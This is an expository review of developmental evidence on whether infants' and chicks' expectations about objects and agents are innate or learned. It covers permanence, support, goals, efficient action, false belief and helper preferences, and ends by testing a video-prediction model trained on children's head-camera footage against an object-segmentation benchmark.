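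Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that such infants respond only to what is new and what is familiar. They wrote looking time as a sum. L is the general level of looking. C_S is added if the screen's movement differs from the one the infant got used to, and subtracted if it is the same. C_B works in the same way for the presence of the box. P is added for an impossible event and subtracted for a possible one. For an infant used to the full swing with no box, this gives:

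Impossible event: L − C_S + C_B + P

Possible event: L + C_S + C_B − P

The difference is 2P − 2C_S. Infants might look longer at the impossible event because it surprises them, which would make P positive, or because they haven't finished taking in the full swing and still prefer it to a new movement, which would make C_S negative. To separate these explanations, Bogartz and colleagues familiarized 36 infants with one of three events, a third of the infants with each, and then tested every infant on all three events and a fourth. They concluded that novelty and familiarity explained the looking times and that impossibility did not matter. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the first event fewer times were more likely to prefer the familiar movement.

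The control group from 1985 provides a partial answer. Both events were possible for those infants, so the P terms cancel and the difference is −2C_S. A preference for the familiar swing strong enough to explain the main result should have appeared in the control group too. Overall it did not, but it appeared briefly in the infants who saw the full swing first, so the concern raised by Bogartz and colleagues had some basis.

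Not every measure agrees with looking time. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* measured pupil size instead, and found a response to violations involving hidden objects at 18 months but none at 10. The studies that Kunin and colleagues pooled make it hard to attribute every positive result to novelty, but the age at which infants represent hidden objects seems to depend a good deal on how researchers test for it.

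Whether young infants perceive a moving object's path as continuous also depends on how much of the path is hidden. In one series of experiments that Bremner and colleagues review, infants watched a ball roll behind a wide screen and out the other side. The experimenters then removed the screen and showed the ball moving along either an unbroken path or one with a gap in the middle. Four-month-olds looked longer at the unbroken path, so they had apparently seen two separate stretches of movement. Six-month-olds looked longer at the path with the gap. When the screen was only slightly wider than the ball, four-month-olds did too, while two-month-olds had no preference. In eye-tracking studies, four-month-olds got better at looking ahead to where the ball would come out if they had first watched it roll with no screen in the way, which is fairly direct evidence that experience helps.

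A defender of innate continuity can reply that infants have the principle all along but that poor memory or clumsy eye movements keep them from applying it. Bremner and colleagues accept that this is possible but prefer their own account, which they consider simpler. Infant studies alone can't settle the question, because even the youngest infants who succeed have had weeks of visual experience.

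### Support and gravity

There is much clearer evidence of learning for support, the relation between a box and the shelf that holds it up. Renée Baillargeon and her collaborators traced this learning through a series of stages. At about three months, infants look longer if a box stays up without touching a platform, but they accept any contact, even with the platform's side. By about five months, they expect the box to fall unless it is on top. At about six and a half months, they also look longer when a hand pushes the box until only about 15% of its base is on the platform, an event that five-and-a-half-month-olds accept. The older infants did not look longer at the same position when the hand kept a firm grip on the box, so the overhang alone did not attract them. Infants do not take the box's shape into account until around their first birthday, when they expect a lopsided box to tip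 over if its heavier end hangs off the edge.

The order in which infants' expectations about support develop makes sense if they start with a crude rule and refine it as they see more things fall. Maturation can also produce a sequence, but it's hard to see why a maturing principle of support would include a stage in which infants expect boxes to stick to walls.

The evidence that knowledge of gravity in general is innate is weak. Spelke and her colleagues reported in 1992 that young infants reacted as if they expected objects to obey continuity and solidity, but not gravity or inertia, and her later lists of core principles omit both. Three-month-olds do react to a box hanging in mid-air, but by then they have seen many objects fall.

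### Chicks in a world without hiding, and in a world with teleporting

Controlled rearing removes the uncertainty about earlier experience. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to carry them to individual chambers with a display on each of two facing walls. The only object a chick could see was virtual. The food was loose grain, because a heap of grain doesn't hold together as an object does. Chicks imprint on, or become attached to, the first conspicuous thing they see and try to rejoin it when it disappears, so where they search suggests where they expect it to be.

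Eight chicks spent their first four days with a red, three-lobed object that moved around an otherwise empty virtual room. Nothing ever passed in front of the object, but it switched to the display on the opposite wall every two hours, so its path was not perfectly continuous. In later tests, two screens rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object.

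In a harder test, one of the screens slid to the middle of the room, covered the object and slid back, apparently taking the object with it. The chicks had last seen the object halfway between the two screens' final positions, so going to where it vanished would not have helped them. Seven of the eight still favoured the correct screen. A chick could pass this test by following whichever screen had covered the object, but it would have needed that rule from the start, since it had never seen a screen.

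For the second experiment, Wood and colleagues raised eight more chicks with screens from the start. Four saw a natural world, in which the object always reappeared from behind the screen it had gone behind. The other four saw a teleporting world, in which it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, although no continuous path could have taken it there. Each chick saw thousands of these events. In the test, the object went behind a screen and the screens stayed up. All eight chicks, including the four from the teleporting world, spent more of the first minute near the screen where the object had disappeared.

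A pure predictor should have learned to expect teleporting. Both worlds followed a rule without exceptions, so they were equally predictable, and a predictive objective favours neither rule. Even a strong initial bias would not last. Suppose a learner starts with odds of a million to one that objects stay rather than switch, and assumes that each rule fails 1% of the time. Every switch it sees multiplies the odds in favour of switching by 0.99/0.01 = 99. After four switches, the odds are 99⁴/1,000,000, or about 96 to 1 in favour of switching. If it kept confidently predicting that objects stay, it would incur a large prediction loss at every reappearance.

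The chicks can't have been too busy learning other things, either. A model trained on ordinary video has to use its limited capacity to predict leaves, faces and traffic as well as a hidden ball. The chicks' world contained one object on a white background, so the side on which it would reappear was one of the few things to predict.

The chicks' searches may not reflect their predictions. A chick might have learned where the object would come out and still have run to where it went in, because its attachment drove it there. In that case, the innate part would be a fixed way of acting, and the chick's learning could be as flexible as any predictor's. The harder test would have helped rule this out, but Wood and colleagues used it only with the chicks that had never seen anything hidden. They take the result as evidence of a limit on what chicks can learn. Testing that interpretation would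 require measuring what chicks from the teleporting world anticipate, for example by recording which side they look at just before the screens drop.

The samples are also small. Automation gave an average of 1,661 test trials per chick in the second experiment, so there is little doubt about how these birds behaved, but four chicks provide little evidence about variation among chicks. If each chick were equally likely to favour either screen, all four would favour the natural one about one time in sixteen. The first experiment's result is better supported, because the pattern held for all eight chicks and agrees with several earlier studies.

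### What could put objects into a brain before birth

Wood and colleagues think an expectation of object permanence could develop before an animal opens its eyes, without genes that encode the concept. During this period, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. Each wave is a bounded patch that holds together and moves along a connected path, much as an object's image would. Brains also have a learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a connection between two nerve cells according to the order and timing of their firing and favours patterns that change continuously. Simulated networks that combine the waves with this rule develop useful biases for vision before they receive any images. If a critical period then closes and slows further learning, the bias could survive thousands of counterexamples.

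The experiments did not measure or alter the waves, so this is a hypothesis about the chicks, and Wood and colleagues present the role of critical periods as speculation. If it is right, the chicks' expectation would be innate in the sense that it precedes all visual experience, but it would still come from something like training, on data that the brain produces. The chicks' advantage over an ordinary video model would then be suitable early training data and a way to avoid forgetting what they learned from it. Wood and colleagues suggest that engineers could build a similar "prenatal" phase into AI systems.

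Experience still affects object permanence in chicks. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with an object that moved in visible jumps developed impaired object permanence. Hidden violations of continuity did not have this effect. One possible explanation is that the brain starts with a bias towards continuous objects but needs experience of seeing slow, smooth motion to develop it properly.

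Recognising an object from a new angle depends even more on the environment. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, raised 12 chicks with a moving line drawing and compared them with 11 chicks that had seen the same object with colour and shading. After more than 100 hours of viewing, each chick had to choose between its own object and an unfamiliar one across 12 viewpoint ranges. All 11 comparison chicks succeeded. The chicks raised with line drawings performed no better than chance as a group, and only four of them beat chance individually. Two further experiments, one with a full 360-degree rotation and one with flat shapes, gave the same overall result.

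It is unclear how much of this applies to people. A chick has to walk and find food within days of hatching. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, point out that such species benefit greatly from unlearned knowledge, whereas human babies have parents to care for them. They also list an early ability in chicks that is relevant to solidity. Chicks behave as though a large object cannot be hidden behind a narrower screen, which suggests that they treat hidden objects as keeping their size and taking up space.

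### Categories in the infant brain

Whether categories such as cats and trees are innate is a separate question from whether the general concept of an object is. Clíona O'Doherty and colleagues scanned the brains of 130 awake two-month-olds, and of 65 of them again at nine months, while they looked at pictures from 12 common categories, according to Nature Asia's *Infants can visually categorize objects at two months* (2026). In the ventral visual cortex, a region involved in recognising things, pictures from the same category evoked more similar activity than pictures from different categories. The patterns resembled those of adults and differed between animate and inanimate things. The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* reports results from 101 two-month-olds, with 44 repeat scans.

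A baby who spends eight hours a day awake with its eyes open has had nearly 500 hours of visual experience by two months, several times what the chicks needed to learn to recognise an object. The categories tested were also ones that babies commonly see. And the infants' brain activity resembled that of two artificial networks that had to learn their categories from training on internet pictures. So the scans are compatible with fast learning, and Nature Asia's summary leaves open how much of the organisation is present from birth.

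Development was also uneven. The lateral occipitotemporal cortex, which supports shape perception, showed no sign of the categories at two months and only a little at nine. Rhodri Cusack, who runs the lab where O'Doherty did the work, suggests that the categories may not develop there until babies can reach for and grasp things. O'Doherty mentions another possibility, that each infant has some structure there but it varies between infants. If Cusack is right, some of what people know about the shape of objects depends on handling them, which training on video prediction does not provide.

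Even in the ventral cortex, the result shows only decodability, the lowest of the three grades of sharing a concept. O'Doherty told The Transmitter that the infants can distinguish a cat, but asked, "do they know what that is, what it means?"

A study with electrodes on the scalp points to later and more gradual development. Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, showed 45 infants a rapid stream of grey pictures, largely matched for brightness, contrast and similar properties. Responses specific to faces appeared at four to six months, and those specific to limbs and places at about six to eight. The youngest group, at three to four months, responded strongly to the pictures in general but showed no reliable response specific to any category. Scalp electrodes may miss patterns that a scanner picks up, and each picture lasted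 less than a quarter of a second, so the two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The order in which the responses appeared fits what babies see. Faces make up about 25% of what infants see up to three months of age and hands less than 10%, but hands become about as common as faces around the first birthday.

Animal studies can withhold an experience to test whether a concept depends on it. Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see a face; their caretakers wore welding masks. Scans showed that these monkeys lacked the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, although they had patches for other categories, such as hands. Unlike other monkeys, they also did not look preferentially at faces. So even faces, the category with perhaps the strongest evolutionary reason to be innate, seem to need exposure, at least for this part of the brain to specialise in them.

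Ostrovsky and colleagues (2009) followed three people in India who were born blind and gained their sight years later. At first they could not use cues such as continuous outlines to work out which regions of a still picture belonged to one object, but they did far better when the objects moved. After 10 to 18 months of seeing, they could also interpret many still pictures. The four-month-olds showed much the same pattern with the rod, using motion but not alignment. Together, these results suggest that grouping by motion needs little visual experience and that people may use motion to learn the static cues.

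Other results of this kind favour innate structure. Versace and Vallortigara describe children aged 8 to 16 who gained their sight after early blindness and immediately experienced the Ponzo and Müller-Lyer illusions, in which surrounding lines make equal lengths look unequal. Many textbooks attribute these illusions to a lifetime of looking at corners and receding roads, which these children had not had. In both studies, years without sight may also have changed the brain, so late-sighted people are an imperfect substitute for newborns.

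### Four counterexamples on a screen

If the principles of continuity and solidity were fixed for life, people should keep them even after seeing evidence against them. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, tested this with adults and with children aged four to six. In the experiments on objects, 78 adults and 36 children saw animated events that broke a principle. In one violation of continuity, for example, an apple went down behind one of two screens and turned up behind the other. After four or six such events, most participants predicted that the next object would switch screens too. Four events had as much effect as six. Participants also applied the new rule when doors replaced the screens and, somewhat less often, when objects moved sideways instead of down. People similarly suspended solidity, the contact rule, and principles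 about agents.

This is nearly the same event that four chicks saw thousands of times without changing how they searched. The people, however, were asked what would happen next in a video, and they had long experience of seeing impossible things on screens. Some explained the events by a hidden passage or a hole in the wall, and a few thought somebody had edited the videos. About a third accepted the violations of physical principles at face value.

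Liu and Xu leave two readings open. The core principles might be less entrenched than the core knowledge account implies, and perhaps learned. Or people might have one set of expectations for the world and another for a particular screen. They mention preliminary results suggesting that infants, too, can suspend core principles with real objects, which would count against the second reading.

Neither reading shows whether the principles are innate or learned, because a learner may readily drop an innate assumption or hold on to a learned one whatever the evidence. The adults behaved much as the odds calculation predicts for a flexible learner, which gave up a million-to-one bias after four events. Their flexibility is therefore compatible with the idea that a predictor could share their expectations about objects.

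### The concepts compared

The table ranks the concepts by the strength of the evidence for innate structure, which here includes any machinery or readout in place before visual experience. The order of the first three is a judgement based on thin evidence.

| Concept | Evidence for innate structure | Evidence for experience | Case for innate structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity, including object permanence | Chicks that have never seen anything hidden search correctly, and thousands of hidden violations do not change their search | Visible jumps impair permanence in chicks; human infants bridge wider gaps with age and practice | Strong in chicks, moderate in people |
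| Cohesion | Newborns see a single rod in simplified displays; motion helps newly sighted people group regions at once | Newborns fail the ordinary rod task; chicks need slow, smooth motion to learn to recognise objects | Moderate |
| Solidity | Chicks act as though a large object cannot hide behind a narrow screen; some infants react to the rotating screen at three and a half months | Infants have had months of experience by then, and novelty may explain part of their looking | Moderate to weak |
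| Gravity | Three-month-olds react to a box in mid-air | Young infants' other reactions do not fit gravity | Weak |
| Support | Little beyond the early reaction to a box with no contact | Infants refine their rule in stages from about three months to a year | Weak |
| Visual categories | Adult-like patterns in ventral cortex at two months | Monkeys that never see faces lack face patches; responses in human infants appear at different ages | Weak for particular categories |

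## Which expectations about agents need innate structure?

People often use "understanding agents" to cover four different abilities, and the evidence for innate structure varies a good deal among them. Suppose a woman comes home to get biscuits from the cupboard where she left them, unaware that her son has moved them to a drawer. An observer who sees that she is alive and moves by herself has detected animacy, and one who sees that she is after the biscuits has attributed a goal. Predicting that she will take a direct route to the cupboard requires an expectation of efficient action. Predicting that she will choose the cupboard over the drawer seems to require attributing a false belief to her. A learner could detect animacy without having any of the other three abilities.

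### Animacy

Adults see life in very simple displays. When Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle in 1944, most of them described characters who chased and fought one another. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) describes the main cue as self-propulsion, in which an object starts moving or changes speed or direction without anything touching it. A single shape on a blank background is enough to give this impression of life. Viewers are more likely to see a short line as animate if it turns to point along its new path than if it changes direction but keeps its old orientation.

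Chicks respond to some of these cues before they have any visual experience. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving dots that marked the joints of a walking hen. The chicks preferred to approach these dots rather than dots that moved randomly or as a rigid whole. They approached the dots of a walking cat just as readily. Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara (2010) showed inexperienced chicks an object that started moving by itself and struck another, which then moved off. The chicks preferred the object that had moved by itself. Other experiments have found that inexperienced chicks prefer face-like patterns to the same features in a different arrangement.

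Human newborns have similar preferences. Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008) found that two-day-olds looked longer at dots moving like a walking hen than at randomly moving dots, although none had ever seen a hen. Torabian and Grossman also list newborn preferences for faces, eyes and shapes that start moving or change speed by themselves. With only two days of blurry vision, the babies had little time to learn these preferences, and the chicks had no time to learn theirs.

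The evidence on faces is less consistent. The monkeys that Arcaro and colleagues raised without exposure to faces did not prefer to look at them, but Sugita (2008) raised monkeys in a similar way and found that they did. An innate preference for faces may fade without exposure, or it may be so simple that it shows up only with certain pictures.

These preferences don't show that a newborn expects animate things to behave in any particular way. A chick that walks towards a cat, for example, can detect animals but knows very little about what they do.

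### Goals

The standard test of whether infants attribute goals comes from Amanda Woodward. In 1998, she repeatedly showed infants a person reaching for one of two toys, for example a bear on the left, with a ball on the right. She then swapped the toys, and the person reached either left for the ball or right for the bear. Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person reached for the ball, even though the arm moved exactly as before. They had apparently taken the bear to be the person's goal.

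Three-month-olds, who can't yet grasp things, look equally at the two reaches. Infants might therefore learn about other people's goals by pursuing their own. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville and colleagues tested this by giving three-month-olds "sticky mittens" covered in Velcro, which let them pick up soft toys by swatting at them. After a few minutes of practice, the infants looked longer when another person reached for a different toy. Ordinary experience seems to matter too. According to *The sticky mittens paradigm*, a critical review, six-month-olds who grasp well predict the goal of another person's reach better than those who don't, but most evidence of this kind is correlational.

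Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, point out two problems with the idea that the mittens teach infants what a goal is. The infants learn too little, because they attribute a goal to another person only if she wears the same mittens and touches the same toys. They also learn too much, because after practising without any barriers and then watching someone reach over one, they expect her to reach in a straight line once it is gone. The practice seems to build on something they already knew. Liu and colleagues suggest that it makes picking something up easier to understand, since a baby can't see how fingers hold a ball from above but can see that a toy moves once a mitten touches it.

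Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, offer another reason for the three-month-olds' failure. In Woodward's test, every early reach goes both to the bear and to the left, so "she wants the bear" and "she wants to reach that spot" predict it equally well. Seeing more of these reaches therefore doesn't change the odds an infant gives the two explanations. An infant who starts with odds of nine to one in favour of the bear will be surprised by a reach for the ball, while one who starts with even odds will have no reason to look longer at either reach.

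Woo and colleagues first repeated Woodward's test with 20 three-month-olds, adding a bell and a change of colour whenever the hand touched a toy. The infants looked for 22.00 seconds when the person reached for the new toy and 22.02 seconds when she reached to the new place. Other three-month-olds first saw the person reach either for the same toy in two places or to the same place for two toys. Those who saw her reach for the same toy expected her to keep choosing that toy, and those who saw her reach to the same place expected her to keep choosing that place. Infants formed neither expectation from passive movements, so they were not just noting what the hand ended up next to.

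On this account, infants assume early that actions have goals and learn from experience which goals are likely. They also seem to learn which movements count as actions. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reports that nine-month-olds who see someone repeatedly touch a toy with the back of her hand do not respond to a change of toy as they do after seeing her grasp it. But the actor does not need to have hands. Torabian and Grossman describe an experiment in which three-month-olds watched a self-propelled box keep moving towards a cone, and were more interested when the box later approached something else. Infants cannot have learned this by moving as the box does, though three months of watching people and pets might have helped.

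### Efficient action

In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues tested whether one-year-olds expect agents to act efficiently. The infants watched an animated circle jump over an obstacle to reach another circle. The experimenters then removed the obstacle, and the circle either made the same jump or took the straight path. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Infants who had first seen the circle jump when the obstacle was not in its way did not look longer at the jump.

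The infants might have known only that agents go straight when nothing blocks them. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, therefore compared two curved paths. Their infants watched a red ball with a face jump 9.5, 8.5 and 6.5 units high over barriers of 6, 5 and 3 units. The barrier then shrank to 1 unit, and the ball made either a low jump of 4.5 units or the familiar high jump of 9.5. Twenty infants took part in each of three experiments, which differed in whether the barrier stood in the ball's way or beyond its goal:

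| Experiment | Barrier at first | Barrier in the test | Looking at high jump | Looking at low jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the way | In the way | 16.2 s | 11.4 s |
| 2 | Beyond the goal | Beyond the goal | 11.2 s | 12.8 s |
| 3 | Beyond the goal | In the way | 12.5 s | 10.2 s |

Taken alone, the first experiment has two simpler explanations. Infants may have found the high jumps more interesting because they were faster, but then the infants in the second experiment should have preferred them too. Alternatively, infants may have noticed that every jump before the test peaked exactly 3.5 units above the barrier, as the low test jump did. The third experiment makes this unlikely, because those infants had never seen the ball clear a barrier that was in its way. If they had learned the 3.5-unit rule from barriers beyond the goal, the infants in the second experiment should have learned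 it too, and they showed no sign of it. Infants seem to expect efficiency even from a ball they have only seen move inefficiently. Liu and Spelke accept that infants may understand "cost" only as the length of the path.

Liu and colleagues found a similar expectation in some of the 152 three-month-olds they tested, none of whom had trained with mittens. The infants watched a person reach over a barrier to a ball. The barrier was then removed, and the person reached either directly or in the same arc as before. When the person's gloved hand picked up the ball, the infants looked about equally at both reaches. When the touch made the ball light up, they looked longer at the arc (15.4 seconds) than at the direct reach (12.4 seconds). This difference disappeared if the ball lit up half a second late with the hand just short of it. So infants can expect people to reach efficiently before they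 can reach for things themselves, but mainly when they can see that the action causes something.

By 14 months, infants no longer expect agents always to choose the action that takes the least effort. In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) showed them two animated agents who had to push blocks aside to reach some apples. When each agent pushed its own block, infants looked longer if the agents took the route with the larger blocks (10.3 seconds, against 8.1 for the easier route). When the harder route had one large block that the agents could push together, infants looked longer if the agents took the easier route and worked separately (7.5 seconds, against 6.0 for the harder route). The infants may have assumed that agents value cooperation, or they may have a separate expectation unrelated to effort.

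None of this shows that the expectation of efficiency is innate. Three-month-olds have already seen adults reach for thousands of things, mostly by a direct path, and a learner trained only to predict should learn such a common regularity. Longer looking doesn't reveal a special system for agents, either. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) scanned 49 adults while they watched events like those in infant studies. Regions involved in attention to many kinds of difficult tasks responded more to unexpected events, whether physical or psychological. One region responded specifically to physical violations, but the study did not find equally clear evidence of a region specific to psychological ones.

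### Beliefs

Until about 20 years ago, most psychologists thought that children first understood false beliefs at around age four. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported signs of this understanding in 15-month-olds. The infants watched an actor hide a toy, which then moved to another box while she couldn't see it. The infants looked longer when she searched where the toy was than when she searched where she had left it.

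Infants could pass this test without a concept of belief, for instance by assuming that people look for things where they last saw them. In the biscuit example, this rule correctly predicts that the woman will open the cupboard. The rule fails when someone has a false belief for another reason, such as a misleading label on a jar.

The findings are also hard to reproduce. In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that two-year-olds look ahead to where a person with a false belief will reach. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 160 toddlers and the involvement of two of the original authors. Only about half the toddlers looked to the correct place even when they didn't have to consider anyone's beliefs, so the test didn't reliably get them to predict actions at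 all. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that several projects by ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 200 infant laboratories, had results that were null or even the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One of these projects studied how toddlers anticipate actions.

Some results are still positive. When 18-month-olds saw an adult try to open an empty box, they helped him open it if he knew his toy had been moved elsewhere, but led him to the toy if he had missed the move. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* describes an experiment over video calls in which infants watched rabbits open boxes for another character who wanted a toy. When the rabbits knew where the toy was, the infants spent 58% of their looking time on the rabbit that opened the box containing it. When the rabbits wrongly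 believed the toy was still in its original box, the infants spent 57% on the rabbit that opened the original box. These are small departures from 50% in groups of about two dozen infants.

Explicit tests, in which children say or point to where someone will look, give much more consistent results. Children usually pass them at age four or five. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, argue that passing depends partly on a kind of grammar that lets a true sentence contain a false claim. "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if she bought the bread, because the sentence reports Miriam's claim. Three-year-olds have trouble with such sentences. If they hear that a woman said she found her slipper, and see that it was really a mouse, they answer "mouse" when asked what she said she found.

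De Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children aged three to five over several months. At first, vocabulary, the ability to suppress an obvious answer and understanding these sentences all contributed to false-belief reasoning. By the last round of tests, understanding these sentences had the largest direct effect. Deaf children with hearing parents often learn language late, and Schick and colleagues (2007) found that they were also late to pass false-belief tests, while deaf children from signing families were not. The grammar may not matter equally in every language. Studies of children learning Cantonese, which barely marks such clauses, have not found that they must master the grammar before they can reason about false beliefs.

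### Helpers and hinderers

Looking times can't show whether an infant thinks an agent wants to be somewhere or only predicts that it will go there. If an infant favoured whoever helped a climber up a hill, it would be treating the top as good for the climber, which goes beyond predicting the climber's movements.

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported a preference for helpers in 2007. After watching one character push a struggling climber up a hill and another push it down, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Later attempts to replicate the finding gave mixed results. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of the 32 infants in their study, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, chose the helper.

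*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) describes the largest test, ManyBabies 4. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.9% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%. If half the infants saw the climber, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so a preference anywhere near as strong as the original one is very unlikely in this test.

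McMillan and colleagues caution that the failure could be due to the test, or even to the pandemic. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a positive result using a different story, about a ball, and measuring looking instead of reaching. But if babies have an innate liking for helpers, it is not strong enough to show up reliably.

Better evidence appears at about 14 months, when infants begin to hand an adult an object that she is trying and failing to reach. This suggests that they think she wants it, although by then other people have been giving them things for over a year.

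### How a simple detector could lead to a concept

A detector that can't tell a hen from a cat is still useful to a chick, because the first animal the chick sees is nearly always its mother. The detector makes the chick turn towards her, and the chick then learns what she looks like by imprinting. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed a similar theory for human faces, in which a simple system makes newborns turn towards face-like patterns, giving a separate learning system plenty of faces to learn from. This would help to explain why monkeys raised without seeing faces lack the usual face patches, since their learning system had no faces to learn from.

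Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) showed that a computer model with one built-in detector could learn to recognise hands and judge where people are looking. The detector picked out moments in videos when a moving patch touched a still one, which then moved or changed. The moving patch was usually a hand, so the model collected examples of hands without anyone labelling them, and learned to recognise hands even at rest. People also tend to look at what they are picking up, so the hand's position at the moment of contact indicated where the person was looking. From these examples, the model learned to judge gaze direction from faces. Infants might use a similar shortcut, since three-month-olds expect efficient reaches most clearly when a touch visibly changes something, which is the same kind of event.

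This kind of learning depends on drives as well as detectors. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, a 2016 review by Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, notes that babies spend a lot of time watching adults, especially those they are attached to. It also discusses Marvin Minsky's idea that children take on goals from these adults through emotions such as pride and shame.

A learner with no such detectors or drives would have to discover agents from whatever data it received. Like the ball behind the screen, a hand takes up few patches of a video, so it has little weight in a predictive objective. A baby can increase that weight by turning towards the hand, whereas a video model depends on the people who filmed its training videos, who partly made up for this by pointing their cameras at other people. Even if the model learned to predict people perfectly, nothing in its objective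 would give their goals priority over the pattern on the wall.

### How strong is the case for each?

The case for innate structure is strongest for animacy. Chicks respond to biological and self-propelled motion without any visual experience, and human newborns do so within days of birth. But this innate structure mostly directs their attention, and it doesn't give them knowledge of what animate things want or believe.

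The case for innate structure is moderate for expectations about goals. Three-month-olds can work out whether someone is reaching for a toy or a place before they can reach for anything themselves, so they can't have got the idea of a goal from their own actions, though they could have got it from watching other people. Infants probably learn which goals people usually have and which movements serve them.

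The case that expecting agents to move efficiently needs innate structure is somewhat weaker, even though the experiments are among the most careful. Three-month-olds show this expectation only under favourable conditions, and efficient movement is so common that a good predictor should learn to expect it. Testing newborns, or animals raised among agents that always take detours, would provide much better evidence.

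The case for innate structure is weakest for expectations about beliefs. The infant findings often fail to replicate and can be explained more simply. The understanding of beliefs that children reliably show at four or five depends on years of experience and, to a large extent, on language.

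## Do video predictors learn to pick out objects they can see?

Cohesion should be among the easiest of infants' expectations for a video predictor to acquire. Nearly every clip shows solid objects, and grouping their patches helps prediction a great deal, as in the sliding mug example. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, using video from cameras that young children wore on their heads. Their Zero-shot World Model combines a network trained to predict video with a few fixed procedures for getting answers out of its predictions. "Zero-shot" means that nobody trains the network on the tasks or gives it solved examples.

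### One whole frame and a tenth of the next

The network trains on pairs of frames 150 to 450 milliseconds apart, with each frame cut into 1,024 square patches. It receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the second frame's patches, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels, so this is a masked-pixel model like VideoMAE.

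The first frame shows what everything looks like. The hundred or so patches from the second frame are too few to show everything's appearance, but they are enough to show how things have moved. If one of them contains part of a mug's handle, slightly to the left of where it was, the network can reduce its error by predicting that the rest of the mug has moved left too. In a test on 100 clips, revealing ten patches of the second frame reduced the error by 65% on the patches that stayed hidden.

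To find an object in a single picture, the procedure invents a movement:

1. Choose a patch on the possible object, such as the mug's handle.
2. Use the picture as the first frame. For the second frame, give the network only the chosen patch, shifted by 25 to 35 pixels, and the corners of the picture, left where they were.
3. Let the network predict the rest of the second frame.
4. Measure how far each point has moved between the picture and the prediction.
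5. Count everything that moved more than a threshold distance as part of the object. Repeat this for eight directions and combine the results.

The measurement in step 4 also relies on the network. The procedure adds a white dot to the first frame and finds where the dot ends up in the network's prediction.

The corners show that the camera is still. Without them, a shifted patch could mean that the camera had moved, since the whole picture shifts then, as it does when a child turns her head. Aw and colleagues point out that animals can tell whether their own head is moving, so a baby would have this information too.

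### Training on what children see

The main training set contained 868 hours of video from 34 children, most of them between five months and three years old. This is about as much as one child sees in three months. Aw and colleagues call the resulting model BabyZWM.

They tested it on SpelkeBench, a set of 547 images introduced in *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (2025). The paper defines objects as groups of physical things that reliably move together when forces act on them. The score is the area that the predicted and true objects share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Two regions of equal size that share two-thirds of their area score 0.5, while selecting the whole image every time scores about 0.1.

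| System | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyZWM | 868 hours of children's video | 0.500 |
| The same network with more video | About 7,000 hours of varied video | 0.610 |
| Mask2Former (best version) | Pictures in which people had outlined the objects | 0.506 |
| SAM2 | A much larger collection of human outlines | 0.622 |
| DINOv3 | Still pictures, without labels | 0.484 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video, without labels | 0.252 |

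BabyZWM did about as well as a system trained on human-drawn outlines, although it had never seen any. The last two scores come from a different procedure, which groups patches that produce activity in the model similar to that of a starting patch. DINOv3, an image model from Meta, scored 0.568 with sharper input. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a low score here may still have useful representations, because the procedure may fail to find them.

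They also trained a network on only 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. At ten waking hours a day, this is about two weeks of experience. The network performed about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks, even when it went through the video only once, in roughly the order the child had lived it.

Another test used 100 pairs of frames in which a hand moved one or two objects on a table. The network received the hand's new position and had to predict what happened to the objects. Some pairs tested cohesion and others tested contact, for example whether a pushed object moves another only if the two touch. BabyZWM was right nearly every time, but the standard was lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real second frame than to the first. On a finer measure of movement, its predictions covered 93% of the distance to the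 real outcome for cohesion and 74% to 79% for objects resting on one another.

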